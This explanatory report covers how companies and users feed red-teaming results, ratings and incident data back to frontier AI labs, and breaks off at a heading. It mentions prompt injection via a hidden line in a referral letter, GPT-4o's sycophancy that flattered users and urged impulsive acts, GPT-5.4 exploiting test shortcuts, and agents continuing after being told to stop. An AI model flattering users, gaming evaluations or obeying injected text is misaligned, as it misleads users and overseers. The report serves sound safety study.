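# How companies and users take part in frontier AI labs' red teaming, feedback and risk sharing

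## What deployers see that labs do not

Frontier AI labs, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Much of the use of these models happens outside the labs, in hospitals, banks, schools and software firms that rent a model for their own tasks. Organisations that use a lab's model in their work or build products on it are called deployers. Deployers learn things that would help the labs make their models safer, and they can share this knowledge in several ways. They can let the lab keep their data, rate the model's answers, test a model before release, report faults for a reward, accept early access on restricted terms, or trade warnings with other organisations in their sector. How much of this knowledge they pass on depends on contracts, privacy law, money, and the point between the lab and the person reading the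 answer at which a failure becomes visible.

### The chain from lab to user

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes a supply chain that runs from the lab, which trains the model, through the deployer, which adapts it to a particular job, to the user, who gets its output. The deployer typically does this work on a cloud company's computers. In a hospital, the deployer may be the hospital itself or a firm that sells it a prescribing tool. The user is a doctor, and the patient is outside the chain. One company can also hold several places in the chain. OpenAI is developer, host and application provider for ChatGPT, as *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) points out, whereas Microsoft hosts a model from the French lab Mistral for other firms to build on.

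Each party can generally see only the components it manages, according to *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026). The lab knows what data went into training, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests, all of which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists among the things outsiders often cannot find out. The deployer knows the task, the local rules and what happened afterwards. A lab's log, if the lab keeps one, might show a request for a prescription and a fluent reply, but the lab would need the hospital's records to learn whether the hospital allows that drug, whether the doctor struck the line out, and whether the patient came back two days later with a rash. Physicians who reviewed records from 16 Kenyan clinics for *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* could check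 the advice against local guidelines and see which harmful suggestions stayed in the final notes. Users understand best what they mean to do with an answer, but they may not know about weaknesses that someone further up the supply chain has already found.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) divides the information that appears after release into data on how firms integrate and use models, how people use the resulting applications, and what impacts and incidents occur. A lab is likely to hold less of the second kind than the first, and least of the third. Even when data passes through its servers, the lab may not be free to examine it, because users and application developers often expect privacy from whoever hosts the model. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which gathered the views of about 200 outside experts for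 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, lists immature information sharing among the main gaps. It repeats an earlier finding that developers do not know how customers use a model unless a deployer monitors that use, or hears about it from its own customers, and tells the developer.

Better testing at the lab could presumably close some of the gap, but tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings, and the same input can produce different outputs on different occasions. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes in unusual detail problems that testing missed. On August 5, 2025, a routing error began sending about 0.8% of requests for Sonnet 4, one of the company's Claude models, to servers meant for much longer inputs. Two more bugs followed later that month, and at the worst hour, on August 31, the routing error affected 16% of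 Sonnet 4 requests. Users had complained since early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their complaints from the usual ones, and its evaluations did not detect the drop in quality. Its privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

Something similar happened in the spring of 2026, when three product changes made Claude Code, a programming tool, worse. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, neither staff use nor evaluations reproduced the problems at first, and one of the bugs had passed human and automated code review and several layers of tests. The company credited the fixes to users who sent feedback or posted examples that engineers could reproduce.

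These faults were in the software around the model, and programmers are well placed to notice bad code because they can run it. The two episodes therefore probably make user feedback look more effective at finding failures than it is. Even so, a lab with full control of its own servers took about three weeks to start investigating a fault that affected 0.8% of requests, and many of the failures that hospitals worry about are far rarer.

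### Flaw, incident, hazard, vulnerability

People who report AI failures use overlapping terms from safety engineering and computer security. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting form, defines four of them. A *flaw*, the broadest term, is a set of conditions or behaviours that allows a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not harm has followed. An *incident* is a real event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. *Hazard* and *vulnerability* both mean a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, but safety engineers use the first term and security professionals use the second, usually for threats to software.

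The form classifies reports by whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it. If neither is true, the flaw is reported as a hazard. If someone with bad intent could use the flaw but it has not yet caused harm, it is reported as a vulnerability. A flaw that has caused harm is reported as a security incident if someone with bad intent could use it, and as a real-world incident otherwise.

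Suppose a clinical assistant that drafts prescriptions sometimes fails to check the patient's allergies. Before launch, a pharmacist tests it on an invented patient who is allergic to penicillin, and it proposes amoxicillin, which is a penicillin. This is a flaw because the hospital's policy requires the check. Since nobody has been harmed and no attacker is known to be involved, it is a hazard. The hospital adjusts the tool, believes the problem is fixed and launches it. Three months later, a real patient takes the drug and reacts. That event is an incident caused by the original flaw, which remains even after the patient recovers. If someone then discovers that a line of text hidden in a referral letter can switch off the check, the flaw is also a vulnerability.

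The scheme classifies near misses inconsistently. Suppose a nurse stops the order before the first dose. Under the definition, this is an incident because a real event violated a policy. But on the form, the hospital would truthfully report no harm to people, rights, property or infrastructure, so it would record the same event as a hazard. Anyone who adds up incident counts from several hospitals has to know whether each one followed the definition or the form.

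The example is realistic. In *RxEval*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 1,547 multiple-choice prescribing questions built from real hospital records. The wrong options would have suited the patient if not for some detail in the file. In one example, amoxicillin-clavulanate is wrong only because the patient is allergic to penicillin. The best model chose exactly the right set of drugs 46.1% of the time, and one common error was to overlook information that the file stated outright. When a model overlooks an allergy, it can be hard to say whether the flaw is the lab's or the deployer's. The model's error is the lab's concern, but a deployer may be able to work around it, for instance with a separate program that checks every proposed drug against the allergy list. A hospital that adds this check has protected its own patients and may see no reason to mention the problem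 to anyone, while another hospital runs the same model without the check.

### Testing an application, testing a model, telling others

A hospital that tests its AI assistant before launch is testing a whole application, which includes the model, the prompt, the records system that feeds it, the filters, and the screen on which a doctor reads the result. In Singapore's 2025 trial of such testing, the AI Verify Foundation matched 17 deployers with 16 testing firms. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes the trial's five ground rules, under which an outside party had to test the application and not just the model. The foundation reasoned that a clinic tolerates invented facts much less than a staff helpdesk does, and that every connection to existing data and systems adds a place where something can break. None of the rules concerned passing results to the labs whose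 models the applications used.

Testing the model means removing the deployer's own components and checking whether the failure remains. In the pharmacist's case, this means putting the question to the bare model many times, in several wordings, because the answers vary. If the model still proposes amoxicillin, every deployer of that model has reason to worry. If it doesn't, the cause is probably in the deployer's own system, perhaps an interface that dropped the allergy field, and the lab can't fix that.

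In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) make the same distinction within red teaming, the practice of deliberately trying to make a system fail so that someone can fix the weakness. They think current practice focuses far too much on the model. They want model testers to use knowledge of the setting to decide what to try next, and deployers to reassess their systems when testers find a weakness in the model. They argue from systems theory and experience in cybersecurity, and do not measure how often testers and deployers exchange findings in this way.

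Salesforce, the business software company, used red teaming by its employees to improve its own models. Over several weeks, more than 100 employees attacked a chat version of xGen, its family of language models, trying among other things to extract customer data or get the model to disparage the company. Salesforce's *Red Teaming xGen Text-Generation Model for Safety* reports that the event produced thousands of prompts and responses, which went into safety training for several xGen models and into a better detector for prompt injection, meaning text that sneaks instructions into a model's input. Salesforce could do this because it owned both the model and the products. A hospital that held the same event on another company's model would finish with a list of failures and some ideas for its own filters, but it could not retrain the model.

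Testing someone's application does little by itself for a lab's safety work. The lab benefits when outsiders test its model and it gets the results, or when a deployer reports what went wrong in use. Reporting is a separate step with its own obstacles, and a deployer can report to more than one audience. A hospital might tell the lab about a problem but not neighbouring hospitals, or tell those hospitals but not the lab.

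### Why one hospital rarely sees a pattern

The case for telling the neighbours is partly arithmetic. Suppose the assistant omits the allergy check with harmful effect once in 10,000 uses, and a hospital uses it 5,000 times a year. If every use fails with the same probability $p$, independently of every other use, the chance of at least $k$ failures in $N$ uses is

$$P(X \ge k) = 1 - \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \binom{N}{j}\, p^{j} (1-p)^{N-j}.$$

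For a single failure this comes to $1 - 0.9999^{5000}$, or 39%. Six such hospitals in ten will go the whole year without seeing the problem. For three failures there is a convenient approximation when $p$ is small. Writing $\lambda = Np$ for the expected number of failures,

$$P(X \ge 3) \approx 1 - e^{-\lambda}\left(1 + \lambda + \frac{\lambda^{2}}{2}\right).$$

One hospital, with $\lambda = 0.5$, has about a 1.4% chance of seeing at least three cases. Twenty hospitals together have 100,000 uses and $\lambda = 10$, which raises the chance to 99.7%. The threshold of three is arbitrary, chosen because three similar odd prescriptions start to suggest a common cause, whereas one looks like an accident. Thirteen hospitals would be enough for a 95% chance.

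Expert review of a sample of outputs has the same problem. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) points out that such review can judge the cases it examines but cannot systematically detect rare and severe failures. The paper proposes a benchmark of 1,100 medical tasks instead. A random sample of 1,100 tasks from ordinary use would have about a 10% chance of turning up our one-in-10,000 failure at least once. Physicians selected and varied the benchmark's cases, so it may do much better than chance on the dangers its makers had in mind.

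The independence assumption does not always hold. For example, all twenty hospitals may receive the same model update on the same day. If the new version is equally likely to never have the fault or to have it twice as often at every hospital, the expected number of cases is still ten, but the chance of seeing at least three drops to 50%. This is less bad than it sounds, because the other 50% is the chance that there is no fault to find.

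Differences between hospitals matter more. As long as the uses stay independent, the expected total is the sum of each hospital's uses multiplied by its own failure rate, $\lambda = \sum_i n_i p_i$. Suppose only two of the twenty use a prompt layout that triggers the fault, and that it occurs there once in 1,000 uses. The expected total across the pool is still ten cases, and the chance of at least three is still 99.7%. But each of those two hospitals would average five cases and have an 88% chance of at least three on its own, so pooling adds little to detection, and the pooled rate of one in 10,000 is wrong for all twenty. If the fault occurs at those two only once in 10,000 uses, the expected total is one case and the chance of at least three across the pool is 8%. A count of failures alone will not distinguish these situations, so the hospitals would have to record the model version and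 set-up with each failure.

A bigger worry is that staff may not notice failures. The formula counts every failure that occurs, but a pool can include only those that staff recognise. If they catch one in ten, the twenty hospitals together can expect one recorded case, and the chance of at least three is again 8%. The true share is unknown, but there is reason to fear it is low. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of a language model that runs on people's own devices, compared confident right answers with confident wrong ones on fifteen features that a user could see, and found the two statistically equivalent. The audit covered only one model and did not measure harm, and doctors can also check answers against a patient's chart. Omissions are even harder to catch, because a missing warning leaves nothing on the screen to question, and Wu and colleagues found that omissions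 made up more than 80% of the severe errors in AI medical advice.

The lab does some of this pooling, but it probably can't do it all alone, even though it handles far more traffic than twenty hospitals. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) describes Clio, an Anthropic system that sorts batches of chats into clusters to find uses nobody had thought of. A related system, Anthropic Insights, gives research partners cluster descriptions and counts but never the conversations, and Anthropic drops any cluster with fewer than a minimum number of conversations or accounts. This rule protects privacy, but it could easily remove a pattern with only ten cases. Chats also don't usually record what happened to the patient. Public incident collections have a different gap. The OECD's monitor, for example, gathers news headlines, which seldom cover near misses on a ward.

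### Four questions for any channel

The answers to four questions determine whether the twenty hospitals ever combine what they know and whether the lab hears about it. The same questions apply to a bank or a school.

In the allergy case, the pharmacist learns of the failure first, then perhaps the firm that sold the tool. The lab finds out only if one of them writes to tell it.

Deployers are not always free to share what they see. Patient records are confidential, and Rao and colleagues note that privacy commitments to business customers can block sharing further up the chain. Labs are not obviously more forthcoming. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that labs pass flaw reports to competitors whose models could plausibly have the same weakness.

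Somebody has to pay for the hours spent reading outputs, reproducing the fault and removing names from the record, and much of the benefit goes to patients treated elsewhere.

A lab can acknowledge a report without fixing the problem. For the Claude Code faults, Anthropic published the dates on which it reversed or fixed each change, so that users could check for themselves. For the prescribing assistant, the equivalent would be a named version of the model that no longer proposes amoxicillin for the pharmacist's invented patient, and a message about it to the other nineteen hospitals.

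## Customer data and ratings: the terms OpenAI and Anthropic offer

OpenAI and Anthropic commit not to train on commercial customers' data by default. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, since March 1, 2023, the company has not trained on data sent through its API, which lets customers' own software call a model, unless the customer opts in. OpenAI makes the same commitment for its ChatGPT products for businesses, hospitals and schools. Anthropic makes a similar commitment for its commercial products in *How do you use personal data in model training?*

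Individuals get the opposite default. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says the company may train on personal ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out. A doctor who types a dosing question into her personal account may therefore contribute more to training than her whole hospital does.

Ratings are an exception to these rules. When a business user presses thumbs up or thumbs down in an Anthropic product, Anthropic may train on the material the user reported. At OpenAI, an individual who has opted out of training can still release an entire conversation for training by rating one reply. A hospital therefore has good reason to tell staff not to rate replies in conversations that contain patient records.

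### Training, evaluation, abuse monitoring and support

A lab can use a customer's text to train a model, to evaluate one (measure how well it performs), to look for abuse, or to answer the customer's support requests. Business Standard's *AI firms sharpen privacy pitch as enterprises demand control over data* points out that a lab that keeps data to run or secure a service does not necessarily train on it, and that a lab that promises not to train on data may still keep it for a while.

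By default, OpenAI logs prompts and responses for up to 30 days to monitor for abuse and enforce its usage policies. It keeps them longer where the law or a threat of harm requires it. These logs could contain the prescribing assistant's mistake with the penicillin allergy, but OpenAI uses them to find customers who break its rules, and the hospital has broken none.

When a customer opts in to sharing data, OpenAI uses it to identify usage patterns, measure model quality, and inform both future evaluation and future training. Because the opt-in does not separate training from evaluation, a hospital cannot offer its hardest cases this way as test questions only. This is a drawback because a question is a much weaker test once it has been used for training.

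Support is the least documented of the four. OpenAI counts support requests as "system data", which is supposed to contain no customer content. OpenAI may store system data outside the region a customer has chosen. A pharmacist who writes to support would do better to describe the failure than to paste in the record.

### OpenAI's three sharing options

Customers can share more data with OpenAI by turning on any of three settings, according to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*. All three are off by default, and only an owner of the organisation's account can turn them on, for every project or for selected ones. By sharing data, the organisation confirms that it has the necessary permissions. OpenAI asks it to leave out anything sensitive, confidential or proprietary.

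One setting adds a thumbs-down button to the model's responses in the Playground, a web page where developers try out prompts by hand. A developer who clicks it can send OpenAI the conversation up to that point, including any uploaded files. Of the three options, this comes closest to a fault report, because a person has looked at the answer and judged it bad. It would suit the pharmacist who tests the bare model on an invented patient, but the doctors who use the finished prescribing tool never see the button.

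Customers can use another setting to share evaluation and fine-tuning data with OpenAI. An evaluation here is the customer's own test, a set of questions with a way to grade the answers, and fine-tuning is further training of a model on the customer's examples. In return for the data, OpenAI processes up to seven evaluation runs a week for free and discounts models that customers have adapted by reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts. In late August 2026, customers who shared the data paid half price for a version of OpenAI's small o4-mini model adapted this way.

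A hospital's test set shows what the hospital counts as a right answer, which a lab is least able to work out for itself. Sharing test sets may have been the most valuable of the three options, but OpenAI is closing the services behind it. Existing evaluations became read-only on October 31, 2026, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* schedules the evaluation service to shut down on November 30. From January 6, 2027, OpenAI will accept no new fine-tuning jobs through its self-serve platform, even from active customers. It directs customers with evaluations to a separate testing tool, Promptfoo. Its notice does not mention the free runs or the sharing that went with them.

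The remaining setting shares all inputs and outputs from the enabled projects with OpenAI. Some organisations get free daily usage in exchange.

### What the free tokens are worth

OpenAI measures usage in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words. The free-token offer began in December 2024, and OpenAI's *Good News! Extended* announced that it would continue past its original end date of April 30, 2025. Eligible organisations get up to 1 million free tokens a day across a group of larger models and up to 10 million across a group of smaller ones. Accounts in the lower usage tiers, 1 and 2, get a quarter of each amount. The allowance resets at midnight UTC, and OpenAI bills in full any request that would take the day's total over the limit.

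The list of eligible models, as it stood in about late August 2026, included GPT-5.6 Sol among the larger models and GPT-5.6 Terra among the smaller ones, but no GPT-6 model. If $q_g$ is the free allowance for group $g$ in millions of tokens, $s$ the share of tokens that the model writes, and $p$ the price per million, the offer is worth at most

$$V = \sum_g q_g\left[(1-s)\,p_g^{\text{in}} + s\,p_g^{\text{out}}\right]$$

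per day. OpenAI charged $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol in August, and $2 and $12 for Terra. The Sol price was a promotion that ran until November 30. The previous price, according to the forum post *Sol now costs over 20% less*, was $5 and $30.

These prices probably overstate what a customer saves, because newer models cost less. In late November OpenAI charged $2 and $10 for GPT-6.2 Sol, and earlier that month it charged $1 and $5 for GPT-6.1 Terra. A developer who declined to share could buy those models instead. The table assumes that a fifth of the tokens are output and that the customer uses the whole allowance every day.

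| | Tiers 1–2 | Tiers 3–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Free tokens a day, larger models | 250,000 | 1 million |
| Free tokens a day, smaller models | 2.5 million | 10 million |
| Value a day at August prices (GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra) | $11.80 | $47.20 |
| Cost a day of buying newer models (GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra) | $5.40 | $21.60 |
| Cost a year of buying newer models | about $1,970 | about $7,880 |

Two thousand dollars a year matters to someone building an app alone. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Anyone getting underbilled for 3.6 terra?*, kevin reported being billed 9 cents for about 2.19 million tokens, mostly on Terra, after expecting a bill of $13 to $14. Another poster suggested that the free-token offer explained the difference. If that is right, kevin's organisation was sharing its traffic with OpenAI, and kevin had forgotten or never known. Output made up 42% of those tokens, and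 at that share the table's figures for newer models would rise by about half.

A large firm has much less to gain. One that sends a billion tokens a day through GPT-6.1 Terra would pay about $1,800 a day, and the 10 million free tokens would save it 1% of that. Unless it limited sharing to a small project, it would share all one billion tokens with OpenAI to get 10 million free.

The sum is very small for our hospital, which uses its prescribing assistant 5,000 times a year. If each use takes 10,000 tokens, the year's traffic would cost about $90 on GPT-6.1 Terra, less than the cost of the meeting at which the hospital's lawyers discussed the setting. OpenAI rewards the quantity of text, so a 10,000-token record of the rare allergy failure earns no more than the same amount of routine email.

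### Anthropic's Development Partner Program

Anthropic's scheme is narrower. Organisations that join let Anthropic use their Claude Code sessions to improve its services and train its models. According to *About the Development Partner Program*, the sharing covers only Claude Code traffic that goes through Anthropic's own API, not chats in the Claude apps or API calls from other software. The description mentions no payment or discount.

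An authorised administrator can enrol an organisation from the account settings if it prepays. Organisations that pay by invoice have to ask their account manager whether they are eligible. Enrolment applies to every member of the organisation, and Anthropic has promised that all of them will be told about it.

Anthropic stores the sessions for up to two years and does not associate the data it trains on with other information about the customer. An organisation can leave at any time, but that only stops it sharing new sessions. If a software firm discovers that its programmers pasted in a client's passwords, for example, leaving won't delete the sessions Anthropic already has. Even deleting a session would not remove what a model had learned from it.

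A hospital's programmers could join the scheme and show Anthropic how Claude helped them write the program that checks drugs against the allergy list. The hospital could not use the scheme to share traffic from its prescribing assistant, even if every patient agreed. Anthropic therefore gets more examples from programming, where users already catch faults most easily, and none from the assistant's use on the wards.

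### The customers who send least

Neither company's scheme is open to customers with zero data retention, a contract term under which the lab does not store their inputs and outputs after answering. Customers need OpenAI's approval to get this term from it, and they become responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's policies. Even then, OpenAI keeps images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, for manual review.

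These customers are excluded almost by definition, because a lab can't later study data it hasn't stored. OpenAI also bars Enterprise customers from sharing inputs and outputs, for reasons that are less obvious and that it doesn't give. It doesn't list Enterprise customers among those excluded from sharing evaluation and fine-tuning data, but the services covered by that option are closing.

The organisations that ask for zero retention tend to be those with the most to protect, such as banks, law firms and hospitals. The labs therefore probably learn most about ordinary use from individuals, small developers and programmers, and least from places where a wrong answer can injure someone. Dropping the exclusions would not change this much, because health and student privacy law would still limit what a clinic or school could share. OpenAI also asks customers to leave out sensitive material,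 which rules out most of what happens on a hospital ward. A separate account without zero retention, used for tests on invented patients, looks like a more practical way to share.

Defenders of zero retention reasonably reply that without confidentiality these customers would not use the models at all. Anthropic more or less unintentionally tested this in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 and began to require 30 days' retention for its most capable models, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. It ruled out training on the data. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes a risk report in which Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could "pose real risks to our business success".

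Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models with data retention, and that Anthropic worked with more than 100 companies on an alternative. One of them said the new safeguards let it use AI in parts of its business where it could not before. Customers quoted in a company's own launch announcement are not a random sample. Anthropic's decision to change an arrangement it had called essential is better evidence that customers objected. Forlini (2026) reported in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* that more companies were turning to open models, which they can run on their own machines. A lab can no longer learn from customers who leave for these models.

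The reply justifies not storing all customer data, but it doesn't show that a lab should get no feedback from customers. A bank with zero data retention can still email the lab about a flaw.

### What private monitoring can recover

Both labs now offer systems meant to detect dangerous use in customer data they cannot read. In Anthropic's system, the customer can store 30 days of prompts and responses in its own cloud account and hold the encryption keys. Software run by the cloud provider occasionally scans the stored data for signs of sophisticated attacks, an Anthropic manager told Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. If it finds any, it sends the customer an alert with details of the conversation and alerts Anthropic without giving it access to the data. An early version was due on November 23, 2026. During the rollout, Anthropic's *Covered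 Models* temporarily allows eligible customers zero data retention on the Fable models for internal business uses.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system, Private Safety Processing. Automated checks look for patterns across related interactions, such as a conversation about weaknesses in a company's software followed by one about remote access. OpenAI sees only the category and severity of an alert. The customer can investigate in its own records and may choose to send OpenAI more information, perhaps to appeal a decision. OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, with written notice. Its staff may then read content that its classifiers flag, when OpenAI is trying to investigate or prevent severe risks.

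These systems may serve their purpose well, but neither announcement gives figures for how many attacks the scans catch or miss. They look mainly for misuse, and for some misbehaviour by AI agents, such as continuing a task after being told to stop. The allergy failure is neither, so no one is alerted when an honest doctor asks an ordinary question and gets a fluent but wrong answer.

In principle, the same tools could also scan records inside the hospital's own storage, compare each proposed drug with the patient's allergy list, and send the lab only the number of conflicts for each model version. Twenty hospitals could combine their counts without any records leaving their storage. But someone would first have to know that allergies were worth checking. Anthropic's Clio would be little help in discovering that, because a lab has to be able to process conversations to cluster them, and a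 cluster of medication questions would not show which answers were wrong.

### When ratings made a model worse

More data would not automatically have helped either. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI said user ratings were part of the cause.

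OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this could happen. In one stage of training, the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes to memory and data freshness. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it separately, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

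OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish a test of the update with the ratings removed, so nobody outside can tell how much of the damage they did. The mechanism is plausible, though. People like to hear that they are right. Suppose each rating reflects the true quality of a type of answer, plus a constant lean $b$ towards agreeable ones, plus independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The expected squared error of the average of $n$ ratings is then

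$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Collecting more ratings shrinks the second term but not the first. With a hundred million ratings, the lab would know very precisely how much users like a type of answer but would be no closer to knowing whether it was good for them. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

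A professional's ratings might favor flattering answers less. A pharmacist who marks down an answer recommending amoxicillin for a patient with a penicillin allergy is checking a fact. But a busy doctor who rates a tidy draft before the patient has taken the drug is also giving short-term feedback.

Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers, staff who spend time talking to each new model, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The formal evaluations generally looked good, but none measured sycophancy specifically. In a trial, a small number of users seemed to like the model. OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

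OpenAI's mistake is easier to see in hindsight. Interconnects AI, a newsletter that discussed the episode, wrote that there are hundreds of signals to check before a release and that relying on qualitative judgment feels risky. Testers presumably have vague misgivings about many models that turn out fine. Overruling the testers was perhaps a smaller mistake than treating the user trial as independent evidence against their concerns. The trial relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped to train the model, so a model that had learned to please raters was likely to do well in it.

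User feedback also helped expose the problem. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days after the release, and by Sunday, April 27, it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI then changed how it approves releases. The safety tests that could block a launch had mostly covered harm by malicious users, and OpenAI had used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress. It now committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to stop a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the user trials looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to publish known limitations with each update. It also proposed an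 optional "alpha" phase for some releases, to let interested users try a model and give direct feedback before launch.

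## Invited testers and bug bounties

OpenAI's proposed alpha phase would take comments from any interested user. Labs also choose outsiders to look for problems, often before a model's release and under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids them to share specified information. They also run bug bounties, standing offers to pay for reports of flaws that fit published rules. An invited tester could well find something like the pharmacist's allergy failure, but a bug bounty would probably not pay for a report of it.

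### How OpenAI ran a red-teaming campaign in 2024

OpenAI has used outside red teamers since it launched its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as of November 2024.

OpenAI's own teams first choose which risks to test, because they have seen the early test results and expect the model to have improved in particular areas. They also consider past policy problems and how the model is likely to be used. Ideally each area comes with a question: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" For the prescribing assistant, the risk might be that the model recommends a dangerous drug for a patient with an allergy when an honest doctor asks for advice. OpenAI gave priority to natural science, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour, among other areas, for GPT-4, but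 put more weight on misleading images and bias for DALL-E 3. Testers can then add to the list or make it more specific.

Next, OpenAI recruits testers to match, who may be academic groups, firms that sell red teaming, or individuals who know a field or how to attack software. OpenAI also looks for a mix of professions, ages, places and languages. Before launching GPT-4o, it worked with more than 100 outside testers, who came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them, according to OpenAI's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

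OpenAI has to decide which version of the model the testers get. An early version without safety measures shows what the model can do, but the results may no longer apply once OpenAI adds those measures. A nearly finished version shows which risks remain. The released product has all its protections, including monitoring and enforcement, but by then users have it too. A pharmacist would probably learn most from a nearly finished version, although it would not include her hospital's own software.

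Testers' instructions describe the model and its existing safeguards, name the priority areas and explain how to record results. Testers looking for unknown risks get more freedom than those checking a known one. The interface also affects what they find. API access lets them run many prompts automatically, while the ordinary product shows them what a user would see. OpenAI has also used special platforms that display several answers side by side, which would help testers spot failures that appear only some of the time.

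Testers usually record each finding in a set format that includes the prompt and reply, or the whole conversation, along with a category, a risk level and the reasons for that level. The reasons may matter most for a medical finding. For example, an engineer can see that a model proposed amoxicillin for a patient with a penicillin allergy, but may need the pharmacist's note that amoxicillin is a penicillin.

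OpenAI staff work out whether an existing policy covers each example and whether the model broke it. If no policy applies, they decide whether to write one or change how they want the model to behave. They can then turn the testers' prompts into a test to rerun on later versions. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI used GPT-4 to generate more prompts like those the red teamers had written. A classifier based on GPT-4 then checked whether the system refused or adequately rewrote the requests that broke policy. The same method could turn one invented patient with a penicillin allergy into several hundred patients with different allergies and drugs.

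This last step justifies much of the cost. Ahmad and colleagues concede that red teaming by people is expensive and that its findings go out of date as models change. They add that testers may suffer from reading harmful material, that a newly found attack can help criminals, and that early access may give testers an unfair advantage in research or business. They conclude by calling for thresholds set outside the lab and ways to hold someone accountable for the risks that testers discover. Without those, the lab alone decides how much a finding matters, as OpenAI did when it overrode its testers' misgivings about GPT-4o.

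### What OpenAI asks of outside testers now

OpenAI still uses red teaming, but it has added other kinds of testing. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three. Independent organisations run their own evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks or deception. When experiments would need a lab's infrastructure, outside reviewers examine OpenAI's methods instead. Subject experts try the model on realistic tasks and score its answers in a survey. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, biology experts worked through their own scenarios with a version trained to answer any request, and judged how much it would help a novice. OpenAI consults physicians through a separate network.

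Testing has also become more technical, because models now carry out long tasks with tools. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) focuses on the "harness", meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control software around a model. The same model can fail a task in one harness and finish it in another. Results also depend on the token budget. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, raising it from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%.

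Scores can also be too high. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests. Excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about six hours. OpenAI now recommends that a report specify what claim the test supports, which system and harness the evaluators used, how much they spent, and how they checked for such distortions.

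A hospital's prescribing assistant is also a harness, so a lab that tries to reproduce the allergy failure in a different setup may find nothing wrong and close the report.

In the 2024 paper and these two later documents, OpenAI credits outside findings to recruited red teamers and specialist organisations, but none to customers with early access. The red teamers found GPT-4o unintentionally imitating a user's voice, and the UK institute found a way around GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards. Reviewers of OpenAI's experiments on its open-weight model, gpt-oss, persuaded the company to change its procedure, and OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Customers may also have found things, but these documents give no example that would help a hospital decide whether early testing is worth its staff's time.

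OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or model credits, though some decline. Payment never depends on the results. The assessors sign NDAs, and OpenAI has published excerpts from the contracts. One excerpt lets testers use their work in noncommercial research, but they need OpenAI's written approval to publish. It treats the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, along with anything the tester created or discovered by using them. Another excerpt is looser and exempts from confidentiality noncommercial research on the public version, as well as most other information after two years.

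The approval clause is meant to stop testers from publishing dangerous methods or trade secrets. OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular have all published reports after such a review. But the clause also lets the company being tested stop testers from sharing their findings with other organisations.

### The Red Teaming Network

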